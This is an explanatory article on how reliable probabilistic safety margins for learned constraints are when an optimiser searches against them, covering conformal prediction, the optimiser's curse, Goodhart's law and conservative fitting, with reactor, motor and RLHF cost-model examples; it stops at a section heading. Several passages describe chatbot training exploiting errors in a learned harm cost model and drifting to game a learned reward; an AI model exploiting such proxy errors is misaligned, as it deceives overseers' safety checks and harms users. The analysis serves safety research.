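# How reliable are probabilistic safety guarantees for learned constraints when an optimiser searches against them?

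## What does it mean to guarantee a learned constraint with a stated probability?

Constraint learning means fitting a model to data and then using that model as a constraint in an optimisation problem. Engineers and operations researchers use it when a requirement has no usable formula, or when checking the requirement thousands of times during a search is impractical. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, list uses as different as the toxicity of chemotherapy regimens and the palatability of food-aid baskets. No fitted model is exactly right, so the usual safeguard is to make the learned constraint strict enough that the real requirement holds with a stated probability, such as 90%. Methods differ in whether they treat the data, the input or the objective given to the optimiser as random, so a 90% guarantee from one method can mean something quite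 different from a 90% guarantee from another.

The clearest example is a membrane reactor in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025), which converts methane into benzene and hydrogen. An optimiser sets five inputs (two gas flows, the temperature, and the diameter and length of the tube) to minimise running cost while keeping the product flow at 50 units or more. A simulator stands in for the real reactor and calculates the flow by solving a set of differential equations. The team ran the simulator at 1,000 input points, added noise to imitate measurement error, fitted neural networks and decision-tree models to the results, and gave the optimiser those models in place of the simulator.

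Language models are a messier case because no simulator computes harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) aimed to make a chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping it harmless. Human annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they also ranked pairs of answers by harmlessness. The researchers used these labels to fit a cost model, trained to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. They then trained the chatbot to give answers that a separate model scored as helpful, while keeping the cost model's scores low.

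In both cases, let x be the output the system chooses. The true constraint is the requirement that has to hold in reality, written h(x) ≤ 0; for the reactor, h(x) is 50 minus the simulated flow. The learned constraint ĥ is the fitted model that replaces it. The residual is their difference, s(x) = h(x) − ĥ(x), and where it is positive, the learned constraint is too lenient. Suppose the model predicts a flow of 52 for some design and the simulator gives 47. Then ĥ = −2, h = 3 and the residual is 5. The optimiser accepts the design because ĥ is below zero, although the design fails the true constraint.

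A margin q makes the learned constraint stricter: the optimiser now has to satisfy ĥ(x) + q ≤ 0. Any margin above 2 rejects the design just described, and a margin of 5 makes the padded model as strict at that point as the simulator. Residuals can be negative too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) complains that a cost model of the kind Dai and colleagues used can penalise benign answers heavily for the terms they contain, whatever the context. (For language models the annotators' safety label fixes only the sign of h, so the size of a residual means little; the error that matters is a score below zero on a harmful answer.)

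The returned decision is the solution the optimiser delivers at the end of its search. For the reactor it is the cheapest design that satisfies the padded constraint, written x*(c) because it depends on the objective c, which is set by the day's prices. A constraint is active when it holds with equality at the returned decision, which puts the solution on the boundary. This happens often. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the learned constraint active at 64% of the returned decisions in one study of the methane reactor. An active constraint leaves no slack to absorb an error. If ĥ(x*) + q = 0, then h(x*) = s(x*) − q, and the design fails exactly when the residual s(x*) exceeds the margin q. Away from the boundary a large residual may not cause a violation, which is why Zhu and Burer measure the model's error at the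 solution separately from the amount by which the solution breaks the true requirement.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search favours high-scoring outputs. Picking the best of ten million candidate designs applies much more pressure than picking the best of ten. With language models, researchers often measure it by how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

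### Split conformal prediction

Someone still has to choose q. The most widely used recipe with a proof behind it is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out for prediction in general. For a constraint it goes like this:

1. Fit ĥ on one part of the data and freeze it.
2. Take m further labelled points X₁, …, Xₘ, drawn from some distribution P, that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration data. Compute the residual at each.
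3. Sort the m residuals from smallest to largest.
4. Pick a tolerated miss rate α, compute k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the k-th smallest residual as the margin.

The textbook version takes absolute residuals and produces an interval around each prediction. For a constraint, only errors on the lenient side can cause harm, so Thind and colleagues keep the sign of the residuals. The margin can therefore be negative if the fitted model was already cautious enough. In one of their reactor runs it was −0.083, so adding it slightly loosened the constraint.

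If m = 99 and α = 0.1, then k = ⌈0.9 × 100⌉ = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest of the 99 residuals. Adding the residual of one more point drawn from P makes 100. If the new residual is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list, it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. In that case it is no larger than the margin, so the padded model is at least as strict as the true constraint at the new point. This is the whole proof, apart from ties, which can only raise the probability. The formula uses m + 1 because it counts the new point as well.

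The argument holds for any ĥ, however inaccurate. A very poor model gets the same 90% guarantee, but its margin may be so large that the optimiser has no feasible solution. The method needs at least 9 calibration points for 90%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With eight points and α = 0.1, for example, k is 9, but there are only eight residuals. When the labels are noisy, as they were for Ovalle and colleagues, the 90% applies to the next noisy measurement and only indirectly to the true value.

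The guarantee depends on the new data point being equally likely to take any position in the ranking. This follows from exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data points stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that once the unordered collection of values is known, their order is a random shuffle. Any given one of n exchangeable values therefore has at least a k/n chance of being among the k smallest, whatever the distribution.

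Exchangeability is also why the calibration points must not be used to fit ĥ. A flexible model fits its training points closely, so its residuals there are typically smaller than at fresh points, and a margin computed from them would be too small. Once ĥ is frozen, the same function applies to calibration points and new points. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that exchangeable data then have exchangeable scores, which the recipe requires.

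Choosing the new point based on the model breaks the property. If an inspector looked through a thousand designs and picked the one with the largest residual, we would not expect that residual to fall among the lowest 90 of 100. An optimiser has no access to the residuals, but it searches over ĥ and q together, so its output is not a random draw from P.

### Four promises

The guarantee just proved is a statement about coverage:

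Pr( h(X) ≤ ĥ(X) + q ) ≥ 1 − α, with both X and the calibration data random.

If somebody draws a calibration set, computes the margin and then draws one random input, the padded model is strict enough at that input at least 90% of the time. This probability is an average over both calibration sets and inputs, so the model may be strict enough everywhere in nine tenths of the input space and too lenient everywhere in the remaining tenth. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this marginal coverage with conditional coverage, which is stronger because it requires the 90% to hold at each given input. Thind and colleagues point out that a random point is both accepted by the padded constraint and infeasible with probability at most α. The failure rate among accepted points can therefore be higher than α. If only one random design in five passes the padded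 constraint, a 10% bound allows half of the designs that pass to be infeasible.

The other average runs over calibration sets, and a plant operator has only one of those. A second kind of promise deals with this, by stating a confidence over the draw of the calibration data:

Pr( coverage achieved with this calibration set ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ, with only the calibration data random.

That is, all but a fraction δ of calibration sets lead to a margin that covers at least 90% of random inputs. The coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a result that *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits to Vovk (2012). With m = 99 and k = 90, the distribution is Beta(90, 10) when the residuals are continuous and independent. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so the plain recipe gives less than 90% coverage for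 about 46% of calibration sets. Reaching 95% confidence requires taking the 95th smallest residual instead of the 90th. This makes the margin stricter, but the guarantee still applies only to random inputs.

Selected risk concerns the output that somebody will actually use:

Pr( h(x*(c)) > 0 ) ≤ γ, with the objective c random and the margin fixed.

For objectives drawn from a stated distribution, the returned decision breaks the true constraint at most a fraction γ of the time. For the reactor, this limits how often the optimiser returns a design that yields less than 50, over the range of prices the operator expects. For a chatbot, the prompt takes the place of the objective, and the limit is on how often an answer does harm. People who ask for a safety guarantee nearly always want this kind. It does not involve the input distribution P, which would cover random reactor designs that nobody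 was going to build.

Language-model work mostly uses a fourth kind of promise, which bounds an average:

E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ 0, where C is the learned cost of answer y to prompt x.

The constraint requires the cost score, averaged over prompts and answers, to stay at or below the threshold. Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter requirement, that every answer have a cost of zero or less, but replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to enforce a condition on all possible answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, illustrate the problem with two prompts. One answer has a cost of −10 and the other +5, so the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds even though half of the answers are unsafe. They call this safety compensation. It also occurred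 in a language model from which they started training runs, whose average cost was already below the threshold while nearly half of its answers had costs above zero.

An average can reflect how bad violations are as well as how often they occur, but only if the scores measure damage. Such an average would expose a chatbot that does catastrophic harm once in ten thousand answers, which looks fine by its violation rate. Dai and colleagues instead fit their cost score to act as the log-odds that an answer is on the harmful side of the line. A score of −10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the first answer is harmless, and +5 means odds of about 150 to 1 that the second is harmful. Averaging lets near-certainty that one answer is harmless offset harm in another, which is hard to defend as a notion of safety. The average also doesn't usefully limit the violation rate. If 99 answers in 100 score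 +0.1 and the last scores −10, the average is still just below zero.

A guarantee can also be nested, with a probability attached to a claim about an average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that Pr( g ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ, where g is the average learned cost of the trained model minus a tolerance. "Safe with 95% confidence" here means that at most one training run in twenty, each with fresh data, returns a model whose average learned cost exceeds the tolerance. A reader who sees only the percentage could easily take it to mean that 95% of the answers are harmless, which the guarantee does not imply.

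An invented example shows that selected risk can be high even when coverage is high. Suppose a reactor has 100 possible designs, and the model is exactly right about 95 of them. For the other five it predicts a flow of 52 where the truth is 47, so the residual is 5. These five are also the cheapest at any prices, perhaps because whatever makes them cheap also cuts the yield in a way that the model missed. Draw 99 calibration designs at random, with replacement, and set the margin to the 90th smallest residual. The margin is zero unless ten or more of the draws hit a bad design. On average about five do, and the chance of ten or more is less than 3%. Coverage is 95% when the margin is zero and 100% otherwise, so it exceeds its 90% target with every possible calibration set, and the guarantee of confidence over the draw holds with δ = 0. Yet whenever the margin is zero, the optimiser returns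 one of the five bad designs, so the selected risk is 100%. Only calibration sets with ten or more bad draws produce a margin of 5, which keeps the optimiser away from those designs.

Conversely, a model can miss its coverage target and still lead to safe decisions. Suppose the model is too lenient about 40 designs, all too expensive for the optimiser ever to choose, and is deployed with no margin. Coverage is 60%, below the 90% target, but the returned decision always satisfies the true constraint.

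## Why do optimisers find the errors in a learned constraint?

The example with five bad designs placed the model's errors where the optimiser would find them. In real problems nobody places the errors deliberately, but Ovalle and colleagues warn that optimisers move towards extreme points and so systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint. This happens because the objective and the constraint conflict.

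A fitted model is too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Its overly strict errors rule out usable designs, which costs money but does no harm, while its overly lenient errors let the optimiser choose designs that fail.

Those extra designs tend to have low costs. In the reactor, more product generally takes more gas or a larger tube, so the cost falls as the flow drops towards 50, and it keeps falling below 50. Suppose the cheapest design that works costs 100. Every design that costs less than 100 must then fail. If the model wrongly accepts even one design that costs 97, an optimiser that finds the cheapest accepted design will return one that costs 97 or less, which must fail. This happens however accurate the model is elsewhere, although a weaker search might miss the error.

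Optimising a chatbot also favours errors in the learned constraint when a user asks for something dangerous. A refusal is harmless but scores poorly for helpfulness, so a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly rates as safe will usually score higher. Optimisation doesn't favour these errors when the most helpful answer easily satisfies the constraint, as it does when a user asks for a soup recipe.

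### On the boundary

When a constraint is active and has no margin, the design fails whenever the true value exceeds the prediction. Picheny, Kim and colleagues (2008) note in *Conservative Predictions Using Surrogate Modeling* that most surrogates are designed to be unbiased, meaning that the prediction has a 50% chance of being above the true value. One of their test cases is a torque arm, a car part that should be as light as possible without exceeding a stress limit. The lightest part that an unbiased surrogate accepts will normally have a predicted stress right at the limit, so the true stress has about an even chance of being over it. A smaller average error reduces how far the stress goes over the limit, but not how often.

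The even chance requires errors that are symmetric among the boundary points the optimiser actually returns. Thind and colleagues give an example where they are not. Designs are points in a square, with coordinates u and v between 0 and 1, and the true constraint is u + v ≤ 1. The model omits u, and its least-squares fit is ĥ = v − ½. This fit is unbiased over the square, with a residual of u − ½ that is positive for half of the designs and negative for the other half. Every objective rewards a large v, so the optimiser always returns a design on the line v = ½, where the learned constraint is active. If the objective also favours a small u, the optimiser returns the design at u = 0, which satisfies the true constraint with ½ to spare. If it favours a large u, the optimiser returns the design at u = 1, which breaks the constraint by ½. The failure rate is therefore the share of objectives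 that favour a large u, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

A learned constraint has no slack at its boundary, and the objective determines which boundary point the optimiser returns. In simulations of two chemical plants, Thind and colleagues found that, in almost every run, a margin covered the model's error less often at the returned decisions than at random points equally close to the boundary.

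### The optimiser's curse

The second effect also occurs in decision problems with no learned constraint. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average for any option picked in advance. But the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest favours options whose value was overestimated.

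Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high, because the option with the highest estimate is chosen, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

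With independent normal errors, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations among three equally good options and 1.54 among ten. Equally good options are the worst case, since the errors alone decide which one wins. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. (These last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation mistake that had made the effect look considerably smaller.) Shared errors also weaken the curse, because they raise or lower all the estimates together and don't affect which option wins.

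The optimiser's curse does more damage in a constraint than in an objective. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that if the estimates contain only simple noise, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though its true value will fall short of that estimate. A reactor that costs 2% more than forecast is still usable, but one that yields 2% less than required has failed. If the model is too lenient by the same amount everywhere, every design on the predicted boundary fails, even though the optimiser can't select for the error.

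A margin works much like a one-sided confidence bound, and selection makes such bounds less reliable too. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows that conventional confidence intervals are unreliable for a quantity chosen through optimisation, such as the effect of the policy that performed best in a trial.

Suppose N designs all lie exactly on the padded boundary, ĥ + q = 0, with independent errors from a standard normal distribution. The margin q is 1.645, so a design picked at random fails 5% of the time. Suppose also that a lower true flow means a lower cost, because both depend on how much gas goes in. All N designs have the same predicted flow, so the one with the largest error has the lowest true flow. It is also the cheapest, so the optimiser returns it, and it fails if its error exceeds 1.645. Ben-Haim's notes give the probability that the largest of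 N independent errors stays below q as F(q)^N, where F(q) is the probability for a single error. The table uses this formula to show how quickly the margin can fail as N grows.

| Designs compared | Expected largest error | Chance that it exceeds 1.645 | Margin that would keep the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1.645 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.4% | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | practically 100% | 3.88 |

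With ten designs, the failure rate rises from 5% to 40%, even though the expected largest error is still below the margin. With a hundred, the margin gives almost no protection.

This case, in which the search favours the most lenient errors, is close to the worst. If cost along the boundary is unrelated to the errors, the optimiser's choice fails 5% of the time, as a random choice would, whether there are ten designs or a thousand. It fails less often if the model happens to be too strict on the cheap designs. Neighbouring designs also usually have similar errors, so a solver that compares a thousand nearly identical designs has far fewer than a thousand independent chances to pick a bad one.

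An optimiser can still return a failing design when its objective is unrelated to the errors, because designs with lenient errors are more likely to pass the acceptance test. Suppose 100 designs fall just short of the true requirement, and all of them score better on the objective than any design that works. With the same margin of 1.645 standard deviations, each has a 5% chance of an error lenient enough to get it accepted. The chance that at least one is accepted is again 99.4%, and the optimiser will then return a failing design. That chance drops to 34% if each design falls short by one standard deviation, and to about 0.2% at three standard deviations, even with 1,000 such designs. This parallels Smith and Winkler's finding that the optimiser's curse weakens as the true values move apart.

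### Noisy estimates and unfamiliar regions

All of this assumes errors of a known size, the same at the returned decision as in the calibration data. A search can also reach places where the model is wrong in a way the data never showed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, treat the two problems as different forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. (Their other two forms involve interventions that change what causes the measure, and other parties who game it.)

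In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Garrabrant classes the optimiser's curse as an example of this form. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable because it occurs with any inexact measure.

The extremal form occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the fitted model was an approximation, such as a straight line that fits well over the sampled range because the curvature there is slight, but may be badly wrong further out. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as it would if a reactor's catalyst broke down above a certain temperature. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change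 can be sharp.

Garrabrant gives an example in which searching harder makes a good measure useless. The measure and the goal are correlated and follow a bell-shaped distribution, except that no point can lie outside some large circle. A search draws k points and keeps the one with the highest measure. As k grows, both the measure and the goal improve at first. With enough draws, though, the chosen point approaches the place on the circle where the measure is highest, and there the goal is only average, despite the correlation among ordinary points.

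Constrained optimisation routinely puts solutions on the boundary of the allowed region. The studies of the methane reactor use running costs that are linear in its five inputs. If the learned constraint were also linear, the optimiser could always find a best design with at least four of the five inputs at the limits of their ranges. If 1,000 training points were drawn uniformly at random from those ranges, the chance of each one lying within a tenth of the range of four given limits would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The chance that any of the 1,000 points lay there would be only about one in ten. A nonlinear model can put the solution elsewhere, but this example shows how 1,000 training points can leave the region around the solution empty.

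The two forms call for different remedies. Against noise, more data help if they make the fitted model more accurate. Halving the standard deviation of the errors halves every margin in the table. More calibration data only allow the same errors to be measured more precisely. Against extrapolation, the source of the data matters more than the amount. Another thousand points from the same distribution would probably miss the corner again, while a few dozen simulator runs at returned designs could expose the problem at once. However, refitting the model to those runs moves the optimum, possibly to a new error.

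A larger margin deals with noise, but how large it must be depends on how common very large errors are. With normal errors, going from 10 designs to 1,000 raises the required margin by only about half, from 2.57 to 3.88. If the chance of an error larger than t shrank only in proportion to 1/t², the same change would require a margin about ten times as large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result for objectives: the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising the measure is merely useless or harmful. Outside the region of the data, the required margin is unknown, because the residuals used to set it all come from inside that region.

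Narrowing the search can mean comparing fewer designs or staying close to the data. Comparing fewer designs does little about noise, since cutting 1,000 designs to 100 lowers the expected largest error only from 3.24 to 2.51. Staying close to the data is the natural remedy for extrapolation. Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it leads to a drastically different domain. This doesn't remove the noise, so the optimiser can still pick the most lenient errors within the familiar region.

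Language-model developers narrow the search with a penalty. A model trained only to maximise a learned reward may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in that reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The usual training objective therefore subtracts τ times the trained model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a larger τ keeps the two models closer. The penalty restrains drift only on average, so the trained model can still occasionally give an answer that the starting model would almost never give.

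## How can a learned constraint be biased towards safety?

An engineer can make the learned constraint stricter, keep the search close to the data, or improve the model where the search tends to go. To compare these approaches, suppose the engineer wants to run a motor as fast as possible without overheating it. The motor's heating at speed x is x², but the engineer doesn't know this and has only five exact measurements, at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The least-squares line fitted to them is 4x − 2.

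If the heating limit is 25, the fastest safe speed is 5. The fitted line doesn't reach 25 until a speed of 6.75, so the optimiser chooses that speed, where the true heating is 45.6. The measurements contain no noise, so all of the error comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. This error grows quickly beyond speed 4.

### A constant margin

The simplest method uses the same margin q everywhere. Engineers also use safety factors, which multiply the prediction by a constant. Picheny and colleagues compared the two methods on the Branin–Hoo function, a standard two-variable test problem. For the same share of safe predictions, the safety factor reduced accuracy much more than the margin did. The factor adds most where the predicted response is high, although the errors did not depend on the size of the response.

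Setting q from the residuals at the training points would make it too small. Cross-validation avoids this by leaving out part of the data, refitting the model and recording its error on the part left out. *Designing conservative surrogates with cross validation* (Viana, 2010, presenting work with Picheny and Haftka) uses these errors to set the margin. For the motor, the largest residual at the training points is 2. Refitting without the measurement at speed 4 gives the line 3x − 1, which predicts 11 at that speed when the true value is 16, an error of 5.

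With a margin of 5, the optimiser chooses a speed of 5.5, where the heating is 30.3, still above the limit. Cross-validation tested the line only one step beyond the remaining data, but the optimiser went half a step further, where the residual is 10.3.

A constant margin can also raise the share of safe predictions without reducing the worst errors. Picheny and colleagues found this with kriging (Gaussian-process regression), which fits a smooth surface through the data and estimates the prediction error at every input. With 34 data points, a constant margin made most predictions safe but left the largest unsafe error almost unchanged. Kriging is so accurate near the data that even a tiny margin is enough to make predictions there safe, which raises the overall share. An optimiser that favours unsafe errors would move towards the large ones that remain.

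### Fits that lean to the safe side

Caution can also be built into the fitting. Biased fitting minimises the squared error but also requires the prediction to be at least as high as the measured value at every training point. With 17 training points on the Branin–Hoo function, Picheny and colleagues found that this made about 85% of predictions elsewhere safe. The method doesn't work for a kriging surface that passes exactly through its data, because that surface already meets the condition. Jakeman, Kouri and Huerta, in *Surrogate modeling for efficiently, accurately and conservatively estimating measures of risk*, use a related condition under which the surrogate's estimate of a risk measure always exceeds the one computed directly from the training data.

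Quantile regression changes the loss function instead. For a chosen level τ and an error r = y − ŷ, the pinball loss is

L(r) = τr if r ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|r| if r < 0.

At τ = 0.9, the loss for an underestimate is nine times the loss for an overestimate of the same size. Raising the prediction by a small amount ε reduces the loss by 0.9ε when the outcome is above the prediction and increases it by 0.1ε when the outcome is below. These effects balance when the outcome is above the prediction 10% of the time, so the best prediction is the 90% quantile. The optimiser then has to keep this quantile, rather than the average, within the limit. Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) call this approach chance-constraint learning in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* and credit it to Alcántara and Ruiz (2023).

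Quantile regression suits outcomes that vary even when the input stays the same. If the strength of a concrete mix varies from batch to batch, a model of average strength will accept mixes that fall short about half the time. A quantile model can add a larger safety margin for the mixes that vary most. But the fitted quantile is an estimate based on scarce data. Out of 1,000 measurements, only about 100 lie above the 90% quantile, and they are spread over the whole input space.

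For the motor, heating doesn't vary at a given speed, so every quantile is x². The fitted model is still a line, and minimising the pinball loss with τ = 0.9 gives 4x, which passes through the first and last measurements and above the other three. Biased fitting gives the same line. This line allows a speed of 6.25, where the actual heating is 39.1.

### Ensembles

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, fit P models instead of one and require at least a fraction 1 − α of them to accept the solution. Each model can come from a bootstrap sample, a set of the same size as the original data drawn from it with replacement. The rule fits into a standard solver through one yes-or-no variable zᵢ per model:

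ĥᵢ(x) ≤ M(1 − zᵢ) for each model i, and (z₁ + … + z_P)/P ≥ 1 − α.

When zᵢ is 1, model i has to accept x. When zᵢ is 0, the large constant M makes its constraint irrelevant.

Bootstrapping shows how much the fit depends on which data points are in the sample, but it can't reveal an error that all the models share. Five measurements can be drawn with replacement in 3,125 ways, and all but five of those draws determine a line. If 90% of these lines have to predict that the motor's speed is safe, the optimiser chooses a speed of 5.82, and the heating is 33.9. Even if all of them have to predict this, the speed is 5.29 and the motor still overheats. More models wouldn't help, because the measurements lie on a curve that bends upwards, so every line fitted to them runs below the curve beyond speed 4.

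Maragno and colleagues also allow ensembles that mix different kinds of model. A quadratic would fit the motor's data exactly and reject any speed above 5. But in an ensemble of nine lines and one quadratic, a tolerance of α = 0.1 lets the optimiser ignore the quadratic. They describe the tolerance as a way to discard outlying predictions, but the solver chooses the zᵢ together with x, so it discards whichever models prevent a better objective, and those may be the only correct ones.

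Ovalle and colleagues call the method a heuristic. They acknowledge some evidence that its solutions are usually feasible, and more often so with larger ensembles, but the method doesn't guarantee feasibility. Each extra model also adds constraints and variables, so large ensembles soon become too slow to optimise over.

### Margins that grow with the local error

A margin can be larger where the model is less certain. For a straight line fitted to n points, the classical regression margin is

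q(x) = t · σ̂ · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the errors, x̄ is the average input, and t comes from Student's distribution at the chosen confidence level. For the motor at 90%, the margin rises from 3.9 in the middle of the data to 5.4 at the returned speed of 5.39. The heating there is 29.1, so the motor overheats. At 95% the optimiser chooses 4.93, which is just safe, but only by luck. The formula assumes that a line is the right shape, and far from the data its margin grows in proportion to distance while the true error grows with the square. With a limit of 100, the 95% margin would allow a speed of 18.7 when the safe maximum is 10.

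A Gaussian process doesn't need such a rigid shape. Given the data, it describes the unknown value h(x) at each input by a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The requirement that h(x) ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − α, called a chance constraint, is then exactly the same as

μ(x) + z · σ(x) ≤ 0,

where z is 1.28 for 90% and 1.645 for 95%. Wiebe, Dunlop and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Approach to Warped Gaussian Process-Constrained Optimization*, extend this to constraints that add up the unknown function at several inputs, such as the wear on a drill's motor over a whole schedule. For an ordinary Gaussian process the conversion remains exact. For a warped one, which transforms the outcomes so that they need not be normal, they derive an approximation that errs on the cautious side.

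The probability in a chance constraint of this kind is calculated with the data fixed and the unknown function random. If the Gaussian process describes that randomness correctly, the probability also holds for the decision x* that the optimiser returns. The data determine x*, so x* is fixed once the data are known. A search with no further information about the true function can't exploit errors that the distribution already allows for.

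The reliability of the margin then depends on the assumed distribution, and in practice the modeller estimates parts of that distribution from the same data. Picheny and colleagues repeated their Branin–Hoo test with 1,000 random sets of 17 training points. Kriging margins came close to their target on average, but with some training sets as few as 70% of predictions were safe when the target was 97%. For the same share of safe predictions, kriging margins still reduced the largest unsafe error more than a constant margin did, but they were large at some inputs where the prediction was already accurate.

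Ovalle and colleagues estimate the local error with a second model, û, fitted to the absolute residuals of the first model, ĥ, and use a margin of q · û(x). This works with any model the solver can handle. But û is trained on the same inputs as ĥ, so it also extrapolates in regions without data.

### Staying near the data

Instead of estimating the error far from the data, a validity domain (or trust region) keeps the search away from there. The usual choice is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs:

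x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

For the motor, the hull is the range from 0 to 4. The optimiser chooses 4, which is safe but gives up a fifth of the possible speed.

A hull can contain large gaps without any data, so Maragno and colleagues suggest clustering the data and requiring the solution to lie in the hull of one cluster. A hull can also be too small. Zhu and Burer cite an argument that with a hundred or more variables, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones, so a model that predicts well must be extrapolating all the time. Maragno and colleagues allow for this with an enlarged hull, which also includes points within a distance ε of the original. The user has to choose ε, and a larger value improves the objective but makes the predictions less reliable.

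The convex hull ignores the outcomes measured at the data points. Zhu and Burer's extended validity domain includes them. It keeps only the data points that met the true constraint, represents each by its input x, measured outcome and objective value, and takes the convex hull of these extended points. A candidate has to lie in this hull with its predicted outcome in place of a measured one, so a prediction that disagrees with the safe examples rules the candidate out. In Zhu and Burer's tests, this usually reduced the prediction error at the solution compared with other validity domains. The extended domain always lies within the ordinary hull, so the objective value is never better than with the ordinary hull.

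The table gives the motor's speed under each recipe, with the true heating in brackets. At the second limit, 15, the true optimum lies within the range of the data.

| Recipe | Limit 25 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 5 (25) | 3.87 (15) |
| Fitted line alone | 6.75 (45.6) | 4.25 (18.1) |
| Constant margin of 5 | 5.5 (30.3) | 3 (9) |
| Biased fit, or 90% quantile line | 6.25 (39.1) | 3.75 (14.1) |
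| Ensemble, 90% must accept | 5.82 (33.9) | 3.87 (14.99) |
| Regression margin, 90% | 5.39 (29.1) | 3.22 (10.4) |
| Convex hull | 4 (16) | 4 (16) |
| Extended validity domain | 3.33 (11.1) | 2 (4) |

With a limit of 25, all the stricter constraints fail and both validity domains succeed. With a limit of 15, the stricter constraints succeed, though the ensemble barely does, and the convex hull fails. With the hull, the optimiser returns a speed of 4, at which the engineer measured a heating of 16. The extended domain leaves out that measurement because it exceeded the limit. But because the line predicts a heating of 10 at a speed of 3 and the engineer measured 9, the extended domain also rejects that speed, which the engineer knows to be safe.

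Margins and validity domains deal with different errors, so it makes sense to use both. Using the constant margin with the convex hull gives safe speeds of 4 and 3.

### Training the model to be pessimistic

Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models in 2021 for problems in which the objective is learned. During training, their method searches for inputs that the current model scores highly, and adds a term to the loss that pushes the predictions down at those inputs and up at the data. For a constraint the signs are reversed, because a high value of ĥ is the cautious one:

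loss = mean squared error − λ · (average ĥ at the inputs found − average ĥ at the data).

Suppose the search finds the speed of 6.75, and the engineer refits the motor's line with this loss. The slope becomes 4 + 1.19λ, while the prediction in the middle of the data stays the same. With λ = 1 the optimiser chooses 5.66 and the motor overheats. With λ = 2 it chooses 4.98, which is safe. The five measurements don't show which λ is right. The steeper line is also too lenient at low speeds. With λ = 2 it predicts −6.75 at a standstill, where the heating is zero. A more flexible model could raise its prediction at 6.75 without changing its predictions everywhere else, but it might have other lenient errors that the training search didn't find.

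*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, by Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), applies pessimism to labelled examples rather than to inputs that a search finds. Its cost models learn from human comparisons between trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that an agent goes through. Such models tend to spread costs symmetrically, but real costs often have a long upper tail because, for example, a robot that hits an obstacle is likely to stay in trouble. The models then underestimate the average cost, and the agent passes a constraint it should fail. To correct this, Li and colleagues subtract a margin δ from the learned cost Ĉ in the loss on trajectories labelled unsafe, which changes the loss from −log σ(Ĉ) to −log σ(Ĉ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. The new loss keeps pushing the learned cost up after it has crossed zero.

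Li and colleagues prove that, with the same starting point and learning rate, their loss gives every unsafe trajectory a higher learned cost than the ordinary loss does. The proof doesn't show that either learned cost is as high as the true one. They also keep training the cost model while the agent learns, so the model can adapt to the behaviour that optimisation produces.

### Labelling or refitting where the search goes

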